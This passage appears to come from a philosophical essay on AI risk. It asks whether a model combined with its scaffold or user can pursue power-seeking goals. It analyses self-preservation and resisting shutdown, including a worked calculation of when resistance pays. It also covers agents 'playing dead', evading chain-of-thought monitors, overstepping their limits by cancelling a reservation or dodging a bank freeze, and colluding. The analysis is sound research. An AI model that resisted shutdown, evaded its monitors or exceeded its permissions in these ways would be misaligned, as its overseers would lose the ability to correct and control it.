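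Today's language agents are still much easier to inspect than AlphaGo or a robot controller that produces no text, which is the comparison Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on the companies. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* reports that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to withhold scaling if the ability to monitor alignment fell beyond a certain level. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

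## Whether the goals of the whole system are enough for the risk argument

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat the sentences in a language agent's files as its goals, and their critics mostly argued about how well people could read those goals or how easily they could misuse them. It is a separate question whether goals of that kind can make a system dangerous in the way Carlsmith describes. If they can, it helps little that the model has no goals of its own, because its software or its users will supply one. The argument that they can has five steps:

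1. Power, resources and continued operation help with almost any far-reaching goal.
2. A competent system that pursues a far-reaching goal will therefore tend to gain power and resist correction.
3. A model together with its software or its users can pursue a goal even if the model alone has none.
4. People will build such systems and give them far-reaching goals.
5. So some systems will tend to gain power and resist correction even if no model has goals of its own.

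The conclusion follows only if "pursue a goal" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3, and much of the disagreement arises because writers use the phrase differently.

### From useful to pursued

Step 1 is about what would help a system, and step 2 is about what it will do. Someone may know that moving to another city would help their career and still stay. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this distinction from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. It argues that the strength of both steps depends on how rational advanced systems are and which goals they are likely to have.

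The reach of the goal matters because resistance has a price. Suppose a system produces *b* units of whatever it aims at each month, and somebody is about to switch it off. Resisting would cost *c* units and work with probability *p*. If the goal has *t* months left to run, resisting pays when

*p* × *b* × *t* > *c*.

With *p* = 0.2, *b* = 10 and *c* = 15, resisting has a positive expected gain only if more than seven and a half months remain. The picnic errand ends within a week, so resisting would be pointless. An instruction to help a company grow for five years leaves 60 months, and resisting then has an expected gain of 0.2 × 10 × 60 − 15 = 105 units. The calculation is the same whether the goal comes from the network, a text file or a person. But some part of the system has to notice that it could resist, estimate the numbers and act on them.

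Formal work on shutdown also makes no assumption about where a goal comes from. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will still accept it in a similar one. They represent an agent as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the world, where the state includes the agent's memory. Such a rule could describe a robot, a model in a loop, or a person who follows a model's advice.

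In one of their results, Gunter and colleagues start with a setting in which every policy that scores within ε of the best possible reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* steps on average. In a similar enough setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best then does so in fewer than *N* + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown but that it can leave. An owner who closes the chat with an OpenClaw agent and forgets its 30-minute timer unintentionally leaves it in a state like this. Gunter and colleagues think that near-optimal agents for real-world goals are extremely unlikely ever to exist, so the theorem is more useful as a guide to how shutdown can fail than as a guarantee about any product.

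### Three meanings of "goal"

In the loosest sense, a system has a goal if its overall behaviour steers toward an outcome and adjusts to obstacles. A narrower sense requires the model to contain an internal state that represents the outcome and drives its choices, as an ambition drives a person. Some writers also require that no person chose the outcome. Different steps of the risk argument rely on different senses.

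| Kind of goal | Claim that depends on it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour of the whole steers toward an outcome | The system will gain power and get around obstacles | The system is dangerous only as an ordinary machine is |
| The model represents the outcome internally | The aim survives when people change the prompt or the scaffold, and every copy of the model shares it | People can change the aim by changing the text, and different systems have different aims |
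| No person chose the outcome | The power-seeking is unintended, and humanity as a whole loses power | The harm is somebody's misuse of the system |

Steps 2 and 3 use the loosest meaning of "goal", so the five-step argument does not need an inner goal. A model that receives the sentence "help this company grow" in every call can work out each time that a shutdown would get in the way. It is hard to show that a model has an inner goal. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, warn that a probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. To show that a network uses information, researchers have to alter that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.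 Arghal and colleagues tried this on their grid-walking agent with only partial success, so the evidence for an inner goal is weaker than the probe results alone suggest.

The requirement that no person chose the goal could apply to a system's final goal or to the steps toward it. Andrew wanted to get into a gym class, and his OpenClaw agent cancelled a stranger's reservation, though he had not asked it to. Carlsmith's argument concerns power-seeking that people did not intend, and an instrumental goal can be unintended even if somebody typed in the final one. So step 5 requires only that the system pursue its goal by means nobody chose. The philosopher Maarten Boudry sets a stricter standard in *What Does AI Want?*, contrasting the fixed drives of evolved creatures, tied to a sense of self, with the narrow, context-dependent targets of software. He adds that an AI system will sit impassively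 "until the end of time" if nobody asks it anything. That is true of a bare model, but OpenClaw's timer calls the model whether anybody asks or not. A system also would not need evolved drives to make the calculation about resisting shutdown.

### One year, three arrangements

A woman owns a bakery and wants to sell as much of the town's bread as she can within a year. In one version, she asks a model questions about leases, prices and suppliers, compares the answers and decides for herself. In another, she asks it every morning what to do next and does whatever it recommends. In a third, a program sends the model the same question every morning and carries out the reply using her email and bank account.

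The actions are the same in all three cases by assumption. The bakery cuts its prices, rents the shop next to its main rival and buys the only flour mill in the district. In October her bank freezes the business account over an odd payment, and the bakery moves its money through an account at another bank. Buying the mill gives the bakery power over its rivals, and using the second account gets around a check on the bakery.

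| | She asks questions | She obeys | The program runs a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the aim | She did | She did | She did, in a sentence the program re-sends |
| Where the idea of buying the mill came from | Her own comparison of the options | The model's reply | The model's output, perhaps without her knowledge |
| What it takes to stop | She makes no further decisions | She stops asking, or stops obeying | Someone closes the program and cuts off its access to the bank |
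| Who would object to stopping | She would, if she still wanted the trade | She might, and the model's reply might recommend going on if she asked | Perhaps nobody, unless the model's next output treats the order as an obstacle |

The three years are equally bad for the rival bakers. In each, the mill changes hands and the bakery gets around the bank. But identical records don't show that the systems have the same goal, because goal-directedness also depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. If a rival baker had fallen ill in March, the woman who makes up her own mind might have relented. The woman who obeys would have relented only if the reply told her to or if she broke her rule. The loop might never have received the news.

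Gunter and colleagues consider all of these to be scaffolded systems. They argue that a language model cannot act on its own, so it always has a scaffold, which may be as simple as "a human inputting prompts". They also think adding a scaffold can raise the risk. A bare model that writes about seizing power is continuing a story, and nothing keeps the story consistent with the facts. The character may believe it has bought a mill that does not exist. A scaffold, whether a person or a program, can return real results, such as the seller's price and the bank's refusal, and the model's next output has to take them into account. On this account, the woman who obeys gives the model the same contact with reality as the program does.

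One objection to the middle version is that people tire and quit. Fall lost interest in HustleGPT, or had worse troubles, within weeks. If a person who follows such advice has a 2% chance of giving up each week, the chance of lasting a year is 0.98⁵², or about 35%. Any one pairing is therefore unreliable, but if a thousand bakers tried it, about 350 would still be going after a year. Organisations can also replace people who quit, as the espionage group could have replaced an operator, so the objection applies much more to lone users than to firms or governments.

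A different objection to the loop is that its whole aim depends on a sentence that can easily get lost. Compaction can drop the sentence, and in the trading experiments, emails or old transcripts drew agents away from their aims. This objection was strong against the programs of 2023, but it is weaker now that some newer models resist such drift and a program can easily re-send the sentence in every call. Losing text can also make a system more dangerous. If the lost words are "ask me before spending more than £1,000", the loop still buys the mill, but without asking.

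### Whether a group can be one agent

Philosophers had already asked a similar question about companies and committees. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it has representations of how the world is, motivations about how it should be, and the capacity to act on both. They argue that a group can meet this definition if its procedures keep its judgements consistent.

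Their argument depends on a problem with majority voting. Suppose the bakery becomes a company with three directors, who agree to buy the mill if it is cheap and the council will allow the purchase.

| Director | Is it cheap? | Will the council allow it? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountant | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

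The majority votes are inconsistent, even though each director's views are consistent. The board votes two to one that the mill is cheap, two to one that the council will allow the purchase, and two to one against buying. The board can act consistently by letting the first two votes decide, but the company then buys the mill against the wishes of two of its three directors. So counting members' opinions on a question is not enough to work out the group's judgement on it.

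This supports step 3, since a whole can hold a position that most of its parts reject. Carlsmith's automated chief executive goes further, because none of its parts has a position at all. The comparison is limited, though, because directors are already agents who can resign, object or talk to a journalist, while a component that ranks plans can't. In a 2021 article, List himself drew the parallel with AI, describing companies and AI systems as non-human, goal-directed agents that raise similar questions about responsibility.

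Fall and GPT-4 only barely meet List and Pettit's definition. They had a written aim, a shared record of the business and a procedure in which GPT-4 proposed and Fall acted. But the arrangement ended when one member left, whereas a well-organised company would survive such a loss. The thousand drivers on the village road fit the definition less well, because they have no shared aim and no procedure for forming a joint judgement, and each would be content if the others stayed at home. The navigation company and its software come closer to being an agent, and the drivers carry out what the software suggests.

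Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give a more demanding definition in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. An agent's actions always depend on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its repertoire of possible actions, and its surroundings, and they change all three in turn. They concluded that the language models of the time were not agents, but that combining the design of Smallville, the simulated town, with modules such as Coscientist, a system for planning chemistry experiments, might produce one. OpenClaw, which keeps a diary of its own actions and can rewrite its instructions, has moved in that direction.

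The risk argument does not need a sharp threshold for agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want one because people trust agents with responsibilities but only rely on machines, which is a good reason to use the word "agent" carefully. They give the example of a cat that likes to push things off tables, whose owner learns not to leave mugs there. The owner of a machine that did the same would also stop leaving mugs there, without first deciding whether the machine was an agent.

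### Services that check one another

Drexler (2019) objects in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of capable parts need not behave as one agent. He describes a future in which AI systems provide services, and general intelligence comes from combining them. He argues that there is no standard way to merge the goals of several agents into one, and that even rational agents may work against each other. A customer can use this by having one service propose a plan and another criticize it. A customer who doubts one system's answer can also ask a competing system, which is impossible with a single agent.

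Drexler's services are also limited in reach. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This makes *t* small in the calculation about resisting shutdown, so resistance is rarely worthwhile. The port of Bun followed this pattern fairly closely, since the Claude instances reviewed one another's work and stopped when the tests passed.

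This is a good reason to doubt that every system with many parts is an agent, but it doesn't show that none is. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a single agent, and that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, since there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He also considers people who build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making money, a particularly difficult problem.

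He was probably too confident that systems would not collude. For example, he said that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes. Models in a loop can, because each receives the others' messages as input and responds to them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated this way.

Drexler's more recent essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), is closer to the five-step argument than its title suggests. Drexler argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without it left no descendants, whereas training selects for performance on tasks and never for a system's own survival. By default, this produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody prompts it or gives it a role. He writes that the claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking holds only for systems that act on final goals, and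 that many people forget this condition.

All of that concerns what a model is like by default. In a footnote, Drexler lists ways goal-directed behaviour can still arise: reinforcement learning, imitation of the people in the training data, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure. He calls this contingent agency, because developers could avoid it by making different choices. A scaffold that re-sends the same goal every morning is an example of a design that maintains a goal. The disagreement with step 5 is therefore mostly about how often people will build such systems.

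Drexler thinks organisations have better options than handing their decisions to AI. Large organisations already separate planning, choosing, carrying out and checking, and AI could do more of the work at each stage while people still make the choices. He also argued in 2019 that competition gives companies little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. Gwern's law of bottlenecks supports this. A company that makes ten strategic decisions a year, at two days each, spends only 20 days on them, and other work can continue in the meantime.

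But if people make only the strategic decisions, other people or AI systems choose the means. In the espionage campaign, Claude tested weaknesses on live systems before any person had approved a break-in. Drexler's arrangement lowers the risk if the people making the strategic decisions also review the plans in detail, and if the systems that carry out the plans have tight limits on money, access and time. These limits all have drawbacks, and a person who wants the whole task finished overnight will be tempted to remove them.

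### The forklift

Boaz Barak's *GPT as an Intelligence Forklift* (2023) separates intelligence from agency by comparing a language model to a forklift. Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. So strength, measured by what it can do, belongs to a system and not to an individual. Barak thinks that a model trained to predict text provides intelligence in the same way, and that any agent, human or artificial, can use it.

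Barak accepts most of the five-step argument. He agrees that people can build useful agents from such models, and he doesn't claim that humans must stay involved. He argues that the models' intelligence comes mainly from training on prediction. He estimated that this training took 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, and that everything that made it a chatbot was a light adapter on top. He also argues that taking trillions of training steps would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time.

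This matters to the risk argument because it affects how many agents share a goal. If one model serves many users, each with their own goals, a world of many competing agents is more likely than a world with one dominant agent. Suppose a thousand agents run on the same model. If each has a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of acquiring a harmful goal from its own prompt, there will be one bad agent on average, and hundreds of others could oppose it. If instead there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that training put the goal into the shared weights, usually no agent has it, but once in a thousand cases they all do. The average number of bad agents is the same, but when all the agents share the harmful goal, none of them would oppose it. Barak claims only that a world of many agents is different, not that it is safer.

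The share of computation is a poor measure of where goals come from, however. A forklift's steering gear is a small part of its weight, but it determines where the load goes. Similarly, a short period of reinforcement learning could give every agent built on a model the same habit, such as passing a check by any available means. One commenter on Barak's post granted that a model could be intelligent without being much of an agent, but expected this to be temporary, because training on varied and difficult tasks develops both qualities. That forecast has held up better than Barak's figure of 99.9%, now that companies train models to work in a loop. The forklift is still a good comparison for the model that answers the baker's questions, but it fits less well for a model trained to work in a loop.

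### When the aim belongs to a person

If a person set the goal, any harm is most naturally described as misuse, and the remedy is to stop the person. One reply to Carlsmith accepts this description but denies that it makes the danger smaller. It adapts Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a system with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the adapted version, the system is superb at carrying out tasks but has no strategic sense, so an ambitious person supplies the strategy. That person writes the plans, judges when to act and when to hide, and shields the system from detection until nobody else has any power. This catastrophe could come sooner than the one Carlsmith describes, because it requires only advanced capability in the machine.

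The argument's precedent is Stuxnet, the computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet had no agency, and its makers supplied years of planning. It is a good example of a tool that did what its makers could not have done by hand, but it damaged only one kind of equipment. The argument assumes that a tool could help its users permanently defeat everyone else, which would require abilities that no tool has yet had.

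On a whole-system view, this scenario confirms Carlsmith's argument, because the person and the machine together have all three of the properties he describes. But a person misusing a machine still differs in three practical ways from a machine pursuing its own aims. Laws, access controls and police work can prevent misuse, whereas preventing a machine from acquiring its own aims is a technical problem. People who direct machines also leave traces, such as messages and payments. Finally, one person can direct only a limited number of systems.

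The composite has the three properties, so step 2 covers it, and a person who wants power is if anything a clearer case than a machine that might come to want it. But the two cases differ in ways that affect what anyone should do about the danger. These differences shrink as software makes more of the decisions. Someone who makes one decision every ten minutes for eight hours makes 48 a day, enough to direct nine systems that each need five decisions a day. If each system needs only one decision a month, the same person can direct 960 of them, assuming 20 working days a month.

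"Misuse" also implies that the person chose the harm. The baker who asked questions did choose to buy the mill and move the money. The baker who ran the loop chose only to sell more bread, and may learn about the second bank account only afterwards. Calling her case misuse would be as odd as blaming Andrew for hacking a gym. The model did not need an aim of its own either, so the case lies between misuse and Carlsmith's misalignment. The argument about whole systems applies most directly to this case.

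Human aims make it harder to reach one of Carlsmith's later steps, in which humanity permanently loses power. People who seize power need helpers, who may refuse, and they grow old, fall out with their allies and die. Machines that do the helpers' work would weaken the check that comes from refusal. A program that keeps its goal in a file and pays its own bills would weaken the other checks, because it could continue after the person who wrote the goal had died or changed their mind. The baker's loop would run until its money ran out or somebody with access shut it down. If the system were more capable and had a larger aim, anyone who wanted to change the file would first have to get control of the machines, despite any precautions the system had already taken to keep running.
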